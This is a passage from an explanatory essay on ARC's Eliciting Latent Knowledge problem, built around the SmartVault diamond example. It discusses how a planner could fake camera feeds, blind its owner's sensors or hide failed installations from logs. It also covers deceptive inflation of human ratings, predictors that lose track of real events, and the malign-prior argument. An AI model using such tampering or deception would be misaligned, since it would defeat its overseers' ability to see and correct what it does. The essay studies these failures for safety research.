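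If everything that reaches the owner passes through a delusion box, so does the X-ray image. The owner could insist on using the same sensors and motors as the AI, on the theory that the AI couldn't blind the owner without blinding itself. ARC answers that the AI may have built other tools or copies of itself by then. It could also hide the information it needs in the fine detail of a harmless-looking video, or accept being blinded. Similarly, the reward-seeking agent in the delusion box overwrites only its reward and keeps the rest of its information. As with the tiny machines, this failure is only a possibility, and it requires control over every instrument the owner might use, including those the owner hasn't thought of yet.

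An experiment meant to reveal tampering can also cause it. An assistant asked to prove that the cameras are showing false images might propose steps that break a working camera, then present the result as proof. If it can do this in any vault, the result is not evidence of earlier tampering. ARC considers a fix based on the length of the experiment. Exposing existing tampering might take fewer steps than faking the evidence from scratch, so the owner would distrust a vault if a short experiment turned up something alarming.

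In the counterexample, an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering with a vault leaves tampering that takes *N* steps to expose. The quickest tampering (*N* = 0) takes 100 steps and needs no further steps to expose, so an assistant needs 100 steps to produce alarming evidence in an untouched vault.

| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to expose it | Compared with 100 steps in an untouched vault |
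|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | Looks suspicious |
| 600 | 50 | Looks suspicious |
| 1,100 | 100 | Looks the same |
| 1,110 | 101 | Looks safer |
| 2,100 | 200 | Looks safer |

ARC gives the example of tampering that takes 1,100 steps, and says that exposing it takes 100 steps, more than tampering from scratch would. By ARC's own formula, both take 100 steps, and the tampered vault looks safer only if the tampering takes at least 1,110 steps. Even then, it looks safer only if the assistant can't also fake evidence there in 100 steps. If it can, the two vaults look equally safe from 1,100 steps up. The error hardly matters, because a tie is enough to defeat the test. But ARC made up the formula to show that the test could fail, and nothing suggests that real tampering gets harder to expose at this rate.

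### Covert tampering that resembles visible tampering

A plan that puts a false picture on a screen has to specify the picture somewhere. If that part of the plan were slightly different, the screen might show a diamond floating near the ceiling, which anybody would notice. The owner could therefore look for plans that closely resemble visibly fraudulent ones, or interrupt a plan halfway and inspect the vault. The later idea of carrying out half of a cover-up also relies on deceptions being easy to disrupt.

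ARC's counterexample uses a hash, a short code computed from a long sequence, which changes if any part of the sequence does. The AI first installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless the hash of its next 50,000 actions matches a stored value. Changing action 34,279 should have produced the floating diamond, but it cuts the power instead and no tampering happens, so the suspicious neighbour that the owner was looking for doesn't exist.

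Few planners would do this by accident. ARC offers a more realistic case in a chaotic environment, where a change at step 17 alters which actions are feasible at step 140, so editing a plan makes it fail. An owner is also more likely to end up with such a brittle plan if they keep searching and reject every plan for which a slightly edited version is visibly fraudulent. Rejecting brittle plans as well could rule out good plans, since catching a thief may also depend on exact timing.

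### How many working sensors are enough

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves results about what an agent can learn when some of its evidence is false. The agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it. For example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than one that knew which world it was in.

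If any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent does well. By the theorem, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it acts identically in both. Over *t* steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to exactly *t*, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, it could be in the world where the cake reward is the false one. The owner of the vault has the same problem, and more footage of the same kind won't help.

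A limit on the number of corrupt states doesn't help much by itself. Suppose at most *q* states are corrupt, where *q* is at least 2, and the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with *n* risky states in which the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.9 for ten risky states. This happens even to an agent that wants the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence, because the only evidence about a corrupt state's reward comes from that state.

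Cross-checking changes the result. Let the agent also receive evidence about a state while it is somewhere else, as when the robot asks a person in the kitchen whether showering is any good. It can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a state known to be safe from corruption.
- The agent can observe the state's reward from more than 2*q* states.

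In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most *q* of the votes are wrong. In the vault, if a plan can corrupt at most two sensors, five sensors that all give evidence of the diamond's location are enough to establish where it is.

The owner can manage with fewer sensors, because rejecting a plan doesn't require knowing what happened. If three sensors agree and at most two are corrupt, at least one working sensor supports the shared reading. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example with two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. If the reports from both states give the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, those rewards must be correct. An agent that could observe only the reward of the state it was in would be left with three possibilities for the true rewards.

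They conclude that agents with several sources of evidence are likely to be the safest, and they recommend careful human evaluations in a protected place such as a laboratory. For an agent without such evidence, they suggest choosing at random among the options with high observed reward instead of taking the highest. This keeps the average regret below about 0.06 if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can stay where it likes. The SmartVault planner instead looks for the single best-rated plan.

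All of these guarantees need a value for *q*, the number of corrupted sensors. A simulated feed corrupts every sensor, so *q* equals the total number of sensors, and adding more can never bring the total above 2*q*.

### Ratings from an incomplete view

The SmartVault's ratings come from people who watch footage. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a system learns from such ratings. A person receives an observation, forms a belief about what really happened, and rates the outcomes they think likely. Standard training treats the rating as if the person had seen everything, so with unlimited data it favours whatever looks best to the rater.

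Suppose an owner values a safe diamond at 1 and a stolen one at 0, and thinks the diamond is 99% likely to be safe when it appears on camera. A guard that stops the thief 90% of the time, and whose failures are visible on camera, gets an average rating of 0.891 and has a true value of 0.9. A plan that always fakes the footage gets a rating of 0.99 but has a true value of 0.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where a policy makes people overestimate it more and its rating goes up. In overjustification, a policy gives up real value to correct a low opinion of it, as when a doctoral student spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that gets the highest possible rating but isn't truly optimal must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly optimal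 policy that doesn't get the highest rating. In their software example, an assistant can redirect error messages so that a failed installation leaves a clean log. If the user trusts clean logs too much, the assistant learns to hide errors.

Designers who know what the rater believes can partly correct for those beliefs. The owner's rating of 0.99 fixes only the sum 0.99*x* + 0.01*y*, where *x* is the value of a safe diamond and *y* the value of a theft behind faked footage. The values *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 fit, but so do *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 9.9, which would mean the owner prefers the theft.

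In general, let *G* list the true values of all possible histories, and let the matrix **B** hold the rater's beliefs, so that the ratings depend only on **B***G*. A change *G*′ in the values doesn't affect the ratings if **B***G*′ = 0. The ratings determine the true values, apart from a constant, exactly when zero is the only such change that could come from a reward function. In that case, Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In four small tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that allowed for the rater's beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the ratings in that test were ambiguous.

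A sensor that gives different readings for a safe diamond and a faked one would remove the ambiguity. Rating different examples may be enough, even without a new sensor. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a rater who scores four blocks of code and misses the vulnerability in one of them, so the scores are compatible with the rater liking vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth block, in which the rater notices a vulnerability, settles what the rater wants, provided the designers know which features the rater believes each block has.

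For the vault, this would mean that a system can learn from one openly visible theft that the owner dislikes theft. But the inference assumes that somebody can already tell which histories contain a theft, which the owner cannot do. The mathematics recovers people's values from poor evidence, but detecting tampering requires another method.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) extends the problem to AI agents whose evaluators lack the time or capacity to review everything the agents did. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that even an assistant that shares a person's goals must sometimes reduce what that person can observe. It may need to do so to convey more important information, learn the person's preferences, or avoid overloading someone who makes mistakes.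 A person who knows the assistant's policy can still have well-calibrated beliefs. An owner who can't follow the plan doesn't have that knowledge, so a blocked camera is still a good reason to refuse the plan.

### A source the plan cannot reach

In practice, we therefore have to assume that at least one source of evidence about the diamond stays outside the plan's influence, and that the owner knows which one or has enough other uncorrupted sources to outvote the corrupted ones. A simulated feed in the strict sense is then impossible, because it would have to replace every sensor. A predictor trained to forecast the protected sensor can't stop tracking the diamond without making errors, and its forecast would show the empty pedestal before the plan ran. Without that forecast, the owner learns of the theft only in the morning, which is too late if the thief can't be found.

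Whether any source of evidence is safe from tampering depends on who is trying to tamper with it. Most burglars couldn't tamper with a sealed camera that has its own battery and memory. But if a planner can find attacks the camera's owner has never imagined, the owner needs a reason to believe that none of them would work on the camera. A recording that shows nothing wrong isn't enough, because a successful attack could produce the same recording.

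## Does the predictor's model still describe the real vault?

If no plan can tamper with a particular camera, the predictor must track the diamond to forecast that camera's footage, because the footage would show a theft. If a plan can tamper with every camera, the footage may no longer depend on the diamond at all. The reporter can pass on only what the predictor has computed, so the case for honest answers depends on whether accurate forecasting requires the predictor to represent the real diamond or only what the cameras will show.

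### Ignorance or a known falsehood?

When a plan installs a simulated feed and then lets a thief in, the lazy predictor no longer models the diamond, though it still models the feed. By the signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list, it therefore counts as knowing about the cameras but not about the diamond.

| Sign that the predictor knows the answer | "Is the diamond in the vault?" | "Do the cameras show the real room?" |
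|---|---|---|
| The question is about something real | Yes | Yes |
| The rival answers are very different | Yes | Yes |
| The fact has effects that people understand | Yes | Yes |
| The predictor understands the words | Probably | Probably |
| The best forecast would change if the fact were different | No | Yes |
| Part of the computation tracks the fact and improves forecasts | Only while the cameras are live | Yes |
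| That part improves the forecast for this very plan | No | Yes |

A "Yes" about the diamond reflects a lack of information, whereas a "Yes" about the cameras would contradict information the predictor has. An honest "can't tell" about the diamond is enough for a careful owner to reject the plan. But the owner can distinguish the plan with a thief from the harmless one without a thief only if the predictor has kept track of the diamond.

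If the vault's planner simply keeps whichever plan scores best, it can arrive at a theft that no part of the system has represented. A commenter under *Is ELK enough?* doubted that this kind of ignorance could do much damage, because an AI that doesn't know about a theft can't exploit it. That argument is right for a single system that plans with its own beliefs, but the vault's planner may not be such a system.

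### When it pays to track the diamond

Theorists have a precise term for what a perfect forecaster must remember. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the past that is as good as the whole past for predicting everything the model will observe later. In symbols, *b* is a belief state for the history *X* if, for every bounded function *f* of the future observations,

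E[*f*(future) | *b*] = E[*f*(future) | *X*]

Two plans might both install a permanent simulated feed, one with a thief and one without. Every later frame is the same under both plans, so a belief state may treat them as one, even if the plan counts as part of the history. A predictor can therefore predict the frames perfectly without containing anything that distinguishes the two plans.

Feeds can end, though, and a predictor that has lost track of the diamond will then forecast badly. Suppose that following the real diamond costs *c*, in the same units as the training loss. The cost arises because a network has limited capacity, and whatever it spends on an invisible diamond it can't spend on things the cameras will show. Let *r* be the probability that the feed ends and the cameras show the real room again, and let *L* be the extra loss if the predictor has lost track by then. Tracking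 lowers the total only if

*rL* > *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* = 0.001, *L* = 50 and *c* = 0.2. The average penalty for losing track is then 0.05, a quarter of the penalty for tracking, so training favors the predictor that stops tracking the diamond. If the feed ends ten times as often (*r* = 0.01), the average penalty for losing track rises to 0.5 and training favors tracking. The two penalties are equal when *r* = *c*/*L* = 0.004, which means the feed ends in one of every 250 such plans.

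The average over all plans is not quite the right value of *r*, because the predictor can read the plan. If simulated feeds end only when the plan uses a certain kind of switch, a predictor can learn to track the diamond for those plans and not for the rest. Designers who want it always to track the diamond need endings that can't be predicted from the plan. They could restore the cameras on a random 1% of nights and include the restored footage in the training loss.

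All of this assumes that the truth later shows up in the training data. A theft that nobody discovers leaves the same recording as a quiet night, so training can't penalize a predictor for missing it. Designers can also restore a camera only if they know how. A predictor that learned from staged feeds might keep tracking the diamond under a feed that nobody can end, or it might learn to tell the two kinds of feed apart and track the diamond only under staged ones. Both predictors have the same training loss, so training doesn't favor either one.

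The predictor may also be able to delay working out where the diamond is. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, point out that a recurrent network, which updates a running summary one step at a time, must carry forward whatever it will need later. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can go back to its input and compute things when it needs them. A transformer that forecasts the night frame by frame could therefore wait to locate the diamond until it reaches a frame in which the cameras come back. It would pass every random inspection, but on the other 99% of nights, a reporter that read its computation might find no trace of the theft.

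### What trained models hold on to

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that forecast sequences well also rely on the state of the world behind those sequences. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated records of planets moving around a sun. The state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine where the planets go next in Newton's mechanics. On new solar systems, the transformer's forecasts had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

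Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further on small datasets in which the right output was a simple function of the state, and examined its outputs on unseen cases. If the model had organized what it learned around Newton's state, it should have treated orbits with similar states alike. Instead, it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. They also trained it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions, but got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state as input.

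Their test with the board game Othello is closer to the vault. The models saw only lists of moves and learned to predict legal next moves, so the board was the hidden state. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the models on a few of these labels. They then measured whether games that lead to the same board get the same output, and whether different boards get different outputs, with 1 as a perfect score on each measure. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves scored 0.70 on the first measure, and one that started from scratch scored 0.71. On the second measure, the first transformer scored 0.62 and the second 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made the network more likely to give different boards the same output.

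The models were especially likely to treat different boards as the same when those boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

This matters for ELK because a reporter is also a new output trained on a limited number of labels. In Othello, such an output tended to go wrong where forecasting didn't require the true state, and a theft behind a simulated feed is such a case. The need to distinguish states is even weaker in the vault. Two Othello boards that allow the same moves now will often allow different moves later, so forecasting a whole game well requires distinguishing them. If the simulated feed is permanent, no later frame depends on whether a theft occurred.

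The test shows what a model uses by default when it learns a new task, but its activations may contain more. Vafa and colleagues note that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and that being able to read one doesn't show that the model uses it. A better method of training reporters might extract more information from the same network.

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, seems to favor the optimists. It covers an agent that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals in a world with finitely many states, which it can see and travel between. Such an agent must have learned how the world responds to its actions, and anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can recover that knowledge.

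You can use either-or goals to find an agent's estimate of how often a certain action in a certain room opens the door. You tell the agent that, over many tries, the door must open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and that its first move must signal which outcome it is choosing. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome, so the value of *k* at which its choice flips shows its estimate.

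If the true probability is *P*, the agent can handle goals of up to *n* steps, and it succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent, then the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

With *n* = 51 and *δ* = 0.1, the probability of an event that happens half the time can be estimated to within about 0.11. For an event that happens one time in a thousand, the error bound is about 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable and still be ignorant of rare events. Richens and colleagues also construct an agent that is optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next move, even though the world's probabilities can't be inferred from its behavior. It has to learn those probabilities only for longer-term goals.

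This theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, so the thief's bag would be visible to it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that receive only observations, which may be incomplete. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still concern the real states, so the agent has to make the right first move. After that it can move at random, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

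Cifuentes adds that this changes if the goals concern observations, because an agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The clearest example is a world where every state looks the same. The vault's planner has such a goal, since its score depends only on the predicted footage, and the predictor is also trained to match footage. The theorem would help an owner who could already score the system on what happens to the real diamond, but that owner would have little need for a reporter. It is an open question which parts of the world an agent must still learn when its goals concern observations.

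Li and colleagues studied a case more favorable to the owner, in which a model has already learned facts that a new objective then ignores. They trained small networks on sequences from a hidden process with two parts, and the networks learned to represent the probabilities of both. They then trained the networks further with objectives that depended on only one part, and measured how well a linear readout could recover the ignored part and how much the networks' decisions still responded to it.

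Most of the information survived. In the transformers, ignored information that affected the next symbol stayed at least 90% as readable as before, and information that mattered only for later symbols stayed between 57% and 100% as readable. One form of further training left the next-symbol information 98% as readable while cutting its influence on decisions to 15%. Li and colleagues could erase information almost completely only by adding strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights, for 50,000 steps. Even then, information disappeared only where neither the reward nor the prediction of the next symbol depended on it. Three pairs of open language models, compared before and after their makers' further training, also kept nearly all of this information readable.

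A predictor that once learned to follow diamonds will thus probably keep the ability, even if some plans make it useless, but it may not use the ability under a simulated feed. Li and colleagues changed the objective between two rounds of training, whereas the lazy predictor stops updating a variable partway through a single night. Their recurrent networks are the closest match to this. After further training, some of the ignored information had only 1% of its original effect on the networks' step-by-step updating, though about half of it was still readable. Where the ignored part helped to work out something the reward would later depend on, the updating continued to use it under every objective, as one would expect from comparing *rL* with *c*.

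Leftover information can also take a lot of training to find. Li and colleagues froze their networks and trained a new readout on each. The less the activations varied with the ignored part, the longer the readout took to learn. Once that variation had shrunk two-hundredfold, the readout learned no faster than it did on an untrained network, although the information was still there. ELK requires a reporter that takes little compute to train, so the network could contain information about a theft that such a reporter could not find in practice.

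The opposite mistake is to credit a predictor with knowledge that the reporter computed itself. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) used a linear readout to recover the correct probabilities from trained transformers, with an *R*² of 0.93 on easy sequences and 0.78 on hard ones. The readout did about as well on untrained transformers, and using only the last four symbols worked as well or better, so the readout may have been picking up information already in the input. Similarly, a reporter that detected the theft by analyzing the plan would serve the owner well, but its success wouldn't show that the predictor had tracked the diamond.

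### A predictor that takes its own inputs for a simulation

Another predictor might track the diamond carefully and still describe the wrong vault, because in its model, everything it has ever received, including the footage and the plans, probably came from someone's simulation. This differs from the case of a simulated feed, where the plan cuts off the cameras and the predictor accounts for that.

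One argument for taking this seriously begins with an idealized way of making predictions, the Solomonoff or universal prior. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and lets those programs vote on what comes next. Short programs get more weight, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument, which it credits to Paul Christiano, that somebody could take advantage of this vote. It goes roughly as follows:

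1. Some programs reproduce the footage directly. They contain the laws of physics and a description of where in space and time to find the camera, which may be long.
2. Other programs contain a different universe, in which intelligent beings evolve, and output whatever those beings choose to write down.
3. Beings who want influence over people who use this prior could write down forecasts of the data those people care about.
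4. They can be good at it, because they can reason about which worlds matter. They might consider only worlds in which somebody is about to base an important decision on the prior, which rules out almost everything else. A direct program has to spend extra bits to single out the same camera.
5. If a short program is enough to produce such beings, their forecasts may outweigh the direct ones.
6. The beings forecast correctly until an error would get them something they want.

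A neural network doesn't use this prior, but it might reach a similar belief by reasoning. In the Alignment Research Center's example, the predictor concludes that somebody built its simulation to influence predictors like itself and will "cash in" at a key moment.

Ordinary experience doesn't correct the belief, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the indirect explanation is three bits shorter than the direct one, so the predictor starts with odds of 8 to 1 that its inputs are simulated. The simulators copy reality on ordinary nights, so those nights don't change the odds. On a critical night, when a thief takes the diamond and the owner's decision matters, the real cameras would show an empty pedestal, but the simulators would show a diamond with probability 0.8.

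| What the predictor has seen | Odds that its inputs are simulated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1,000 ordinary nights | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| One critical night with an empty pedestal | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| Two such nights | 0.32 to 1 | 24% |
| Three such nights | 0.064 to 1 | 6% |

Both hypotheses predict the same footage on an ordinary night, so even a thousand ordinary nights don't change the odds between them. On its first critical night, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.89 × 0.8, or about 71%, to the camera showing a diamond, so the planner rates the plan as likely to produce good footage. No one has tampered with anything, and the real camera would have shown the theft.

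A truthful reporter doesn't protect the owner here. If the owner asks whether the diamond will be in the vault, the reporter may answer "Probably", because the predictor predicts that its simulators will keep a diamond there. That answer is even a correct translation if the owner is part of the simulation too, since "the vault" then means the simulated one. If the owner asks whether the footage comes from a real room, the reporter answers "Probably not", but it does so for every plan, including doing nothing. The owner can't use that answer to choose between plans and would soon learn to ignore it. The question about causal history has the same weakness, since the honest answer always involves the simulators. All these reports are correct under ARC's definition of success, because it allows the predictor itself to be wrong.

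A conditional question works better. If the owner asks, "Supposing your inputs are real, will the diamond be in the vault?", the honest answer is "No". The predictor can give that answer as long as it still computes what would happen in a real vault. It has some reason to do so at odds of 8 to 1, but much less at a million to 1.

Designers could also try to build a predictor that always reasons as if its inputs were real. Its reasoning would be wrong in any simulation but right in the real vault, the only place where the owner has a diamond to lose. It would be hard to check that they had succeeded, because on ordinary nights this predictor makes the same forecasts as one that reasons as if it might be in a simulation. Another approach is to improve the prior, the system's starting assumptions. If it favored worlds like ours as strongly as a clever being's prior would, the indirect explanations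 would lose their advantage, but someone would first have to work out what that prior is.

Going by the table, the simplest remedy would be to add a few critical nights to the training data, since three of them reduce the suspicion to 6%. But these drills count as evidence only if the predictor predicts that its simulators would have acted on them. In a related discussion, Christiano and colleagues expect a sufficiently powerful learned model to "know" whether an input could plausibly appear in training. The predictor might then infer that its simulators are waiting for a night that isn't a drill.

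The Alignment Research Center proposes mechanistic anomaly detection as a remedy, which should flag the forecast for the critical night. The designers could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. The Center concedes that this may not be enough if even a short shutdown would be disastrous, or if nobody can supply the right answer for that case.

Sceptics doubt that the danger arises at all. The discussion in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* concerns step 3. The beings can gain control only if the prior is harder to use than to understand well enough to manipulate, and the sceptic sees no reason to assume such a gap in difficulty. One reply in the thread is that such gaps are common, because different algorithms can solve the same problem with very different efficiency. That makes a gap plausible in general, but it doesn't show that the gap would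 favour beings in another universe.

Step 5 is also open to doubt. The best-known formal definition of a general intelligence describes something no computer can run, and human brains, the general intelligences we know of, don't look like short programs. If a network instead reasons its way to the suspicion, the odds depend on how it weighs simulated copies against a real original. Counting copies may give odds of 8 to 1 or far higher, but another rule could give much lower odds. The Alignment Research Center itself places this failure in a group it considers mostly more speculative than an AI that deliberately behaves well until people deploy it.

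The strongest reason to doubt that a predictor would suspect it is being simulated may be that training gives it no incentive to do so. Working out such a suspicion takes computation, and if it never changes a forecast during training, it doesn't lower the loss. The same is true of tracking a diamond that no camera will show again, which is why the simulated feed was a problem. The suspicion would have to come from reasoning that the predictor needs for something else, such as forecasting what people will do with powerful computers. That seems unlikely in a system that has learned only about one vault, but less unlikely in one that has learned about the whole world and its own place in it.

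## Must the overseer see how the plan was chosen?

The commenter under Shimi's essay doubted that ignorance of a theft could do much damage. The commenter had in mind a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. Shimi answered that the predictor and the planner may be separate systems. The planner could then prepare the theft while the predictor contains no trace of it, even though the predictor could have found out about the theft if its forecasts had depended on it.

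The commenter had been picturing one network that does both jobs, and replied that a separate planner made the scheme look "so obviously doomed" in the worst case. Shimi conceded in response that the examples apply only when overseers have no access to the planner. Developers must either make sure they can train or inspect the planner, or deal with the list of increasingly indirect questions. Whether they can get that access depends on the architecture and on how early safety researchers join the project.

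Shimi added that the ELK report doesn't mention this need, but one of its footnotes comes close. For simplicity, the report assumes a brute-force search. In the footnote, Christiano and colleagues note that a more interesting system might train one model to propose actions or another to guide the search, and that in practice they would care about ELK for each of these models. They left the complication out because they didn't think it changed the basic picture. That may be right for building a reporter, since the same method could work for every model. The complication matters more for judging a plan, because an owner who attaches a reporter only to the predictor may be examining the wrong model.

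### Why plagiarism is hard to see in the finished work

The commenter's reason for pessimism comes from Christiano's earlier work on informed oversight, the problem of evaluating an AI that understands its own output better than the overseer does. In the original example, the overseer wants to train an AI to make original art but can't tell whether a piece is plagiarized.

Suppose the AI has a library of a million stories and submits a story as its own. Copying a forgotten story takes a single lookup, but to catch the copy from the text alone, even a cleverer overseer may have to compare it with all million. A record of which stories the AI looked up reduces this to one comparison. In an online discussion of the idea, one participant suggested that a sufficiently intelligent overseer could monitor the AI's use of the library and read parts of its memory. Another doubted that the overseer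 could make sense of a memory that nobody had designed to be readable.

Even a small chance of detection may be useful in training. If copying gains the AI one point and the overseer catches one copy in a thousand, a penalty of more than a thousand points makes copying lose points on average. But the penalty doesn't help an owner with only one diamond, who loses it the first time a theft goes undetected.

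In the vault example, the plan is like the story and the planner is like its author. Suppose a plan sends forty digits to the camera's software. The planner chose them because they unlock the software and let a thief enter while the camera shows a simulated feed. The predictor may have learned only that the footage looks normal after such messages, which doesn't require working out what the digits do.

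*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a fact as latent for an agent if the agent can't observe it when making a decision. In ELK, the fact is latent for whoever asks the questions, while the AI that answers may observe it directly or have to infer it. An AI can do better than its questioner because it has more information or because it draws better conclusions from the same information. In the example, the purpose of the digits is latent for both the owner and the predictor. Only the planner knows it, so even a perfect translation of what the predictor knows won't reveal it.

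*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a general principle of informed oversight, under which overseers can rule out misalignment if they know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, endorse the output, and are always right to do so. "Knew" covers all the information in the system, including rules of thumb it learned in training. If the planner sends the digits only because similar plans earned high ratings in training, the overseer would have to know about that habit too.

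### Three ways to connect the planner

The commenter prefers a single network that does most of its computation in shared layers. These layers feed three small outputs: a predictor trained on data, a planner trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a reporter trained by some solution to ELK. The commenter hopes that nearly all the relevant knowledge will be in the shared layers, where the reporter can access it.

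A second commenter pointed out that the shared layers in ARC's diagram predict what will happen *given* a plan, so a planner attached to them would receive the results of a plan it hasn't chosen yet. The commenter suggested building the plan one action at a time. The network takes the list of actions so far, which is empty at first, and the planner adds the next one. The planner's own output layers might still do some computation of their own, so a cautious designer could also let the reporter read their weights and activations.

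Sharing layers should expose a theft that the system has planned, but it gives much less protection against one that the system merely allows. If the planner uses the diamond's location to choose its next action, the network has to represent that location somewhere. But a planner may install a simulated feed only because raters like the footage. It then doesn't need to track the real diamond any more than a lazy predictor does, and nothing in the network needs to represent the thief who walks in afterwards.

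In the second design, the planner is a separate model and the reporter can read its activations. Otherwise, the planner could exploit anything it has worked out that the predictor hasn't. But this access gives the reporter a second set of concepts to translate, and designers have to rule out a human simulator there too. The commenter guessed at ARC's view, warning that the guess was probably somewhat wrong: in theory, the predictor and reporter should be able to search through the exponentially many computations the planner could have done. In practice, on this view, the planner's activations would serve as hints about which computation it did.

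The third design is a brute-force search, in which a program lists action sequences and keeps one that the reporter approves. The second reader asked why such a search would favor plans that look good but are secretly bad, and suggested that the cause might be Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a search over imperfect estimates to pick options whose estimates are too high. An honest reporter still passes on the predictor's errors, though it adds none of its own.

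Suppose, for illustration, that the search covers a billion plans, of which 100 keep the diamond safe, and that the predictor mistakes one in a million of the others for safe. About 1,000 bad plans then pass along with the 100 good ones, so a search that picks among them at random loses the diamond ten times out of eleven. To reduce that risk to about 1%, the predictor would have to mistake only about one bad plan in a billion for safe. The danger comes from the rarity of good plans, and there is no intention behind it for a reporter to reveal.

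| Design | Where information about the theft would be | How a bad plan could get through |
|---|---|---|
| One network with three outputs | Mostly in the shared layers | The planner allows a theft that it never worked out |
| Separate planner | In the planner | The planner exploits something the predictor hasn't worked out, unless the reporter reads both |
| Brute-force search | In the predictor, if anywhere | The search comes across one of the predictor's mistakes |

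The risk also depends on how the owner uses the reports. If the planner proposes ten plans and the owner runs one that the reporter approves, a capable planner can propose ten plans whose bad outcomes the predictor fails to predict. The commenter would instead have raters consult the reporter about a proposed action and train the planner on their ratings.

Lang and Forré give a reason to like this second arrangement. If raters can query the model and adopt its beliefs, their ratings are no longer ambiguous about what they value. But the beliefs have to come from the right model. If the raters query a predictor that missed the theft, they will give the theft a high rating, and training will teach the planner to do it again.

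### Attaching a reporter to the successor AI

The first commenter also asked why an AI that builds a successor wouldn't apply the same safety techniques to it. The plan could include training a reporter together with the successor, so that the owner could question the successor about its plans before it acted. The predictor can't foresee what the successor will do, but the plan specifies whether the successor will have a reporter. The owner could then accept some successors whose aims are unknown instead of refusing them all.

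If a reporter adds 5% to the cost of training each model, the added cost stays at 5% per generation, however many generations there are. Reliability is harder to maintain. If each AI has a 99% chance of giving its successor a working reporter, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 90%.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a smaller version of the problem in an appendix on learned optimizers, models that learn or search while they run. Suppose a predictor identifies the objects in a room, then trains a special-purpose model to simulate their interactions more quickly. This inner model may contain information that the rest of the predictor lacks. To report it, the outer reporter must produce a new inner reporter for every input. Christiano and colleagues don't expect this to slow the system much, because the predictor is already solving a learning problem for every input, and a good ELK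 method would add little work to each.

The real difficulty is that training may not reward the outer reporter for doing this properly. It could apply ELK to the inner model, or it could simply train an inner reporter to answer as people would. Christiano and colleagues call the second option the meta-human-simulator. Researchers go to a great deal of trouble to avoid training reporters in the naive way, and a model that only minimizes its training loss has no obvious reason to take the same trouble. They have preliminary thoughts on three remedies:

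- **Show people the inner learner.** Designers train the system to locate the inner model and hand it to people, who apply ELK to it themselves. Their answers then become training data for the outer reporter. This is a use of a method called imitative generalization.
- **Ask for a certificate.** The system must supply evidence that its answer is good, for example that the answer comes from the fastest function that does well on a broad range of questions. An inner search for such a function could provide part of the evidence.
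- **Do nothing.** Whatever makes the outer reporter honest may also make the inner one honest. Christiano and colleagues don't find this particularly plausible for any of the methods they consider.

A predictor might also have a scratch space and use an inner model to choose what to compute there. If it runs a learning algorithm there, information can build up in both the inner model and the algorithm, so one ELK problem becomes two smaller ones. A realistic AI might contain a messy collection of such models. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea how hard this would be, but thought it might be straightforward once someone has dealt with ontology mismatches.

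The algorithm in the scratch space could even be a new AI quite unlike machine learning. They write that the only question then is whether the existing AI is adequately motivated to align the AI it creates. They think the first remedy would clearly provide that motivation, but they aren't sure about the other two.

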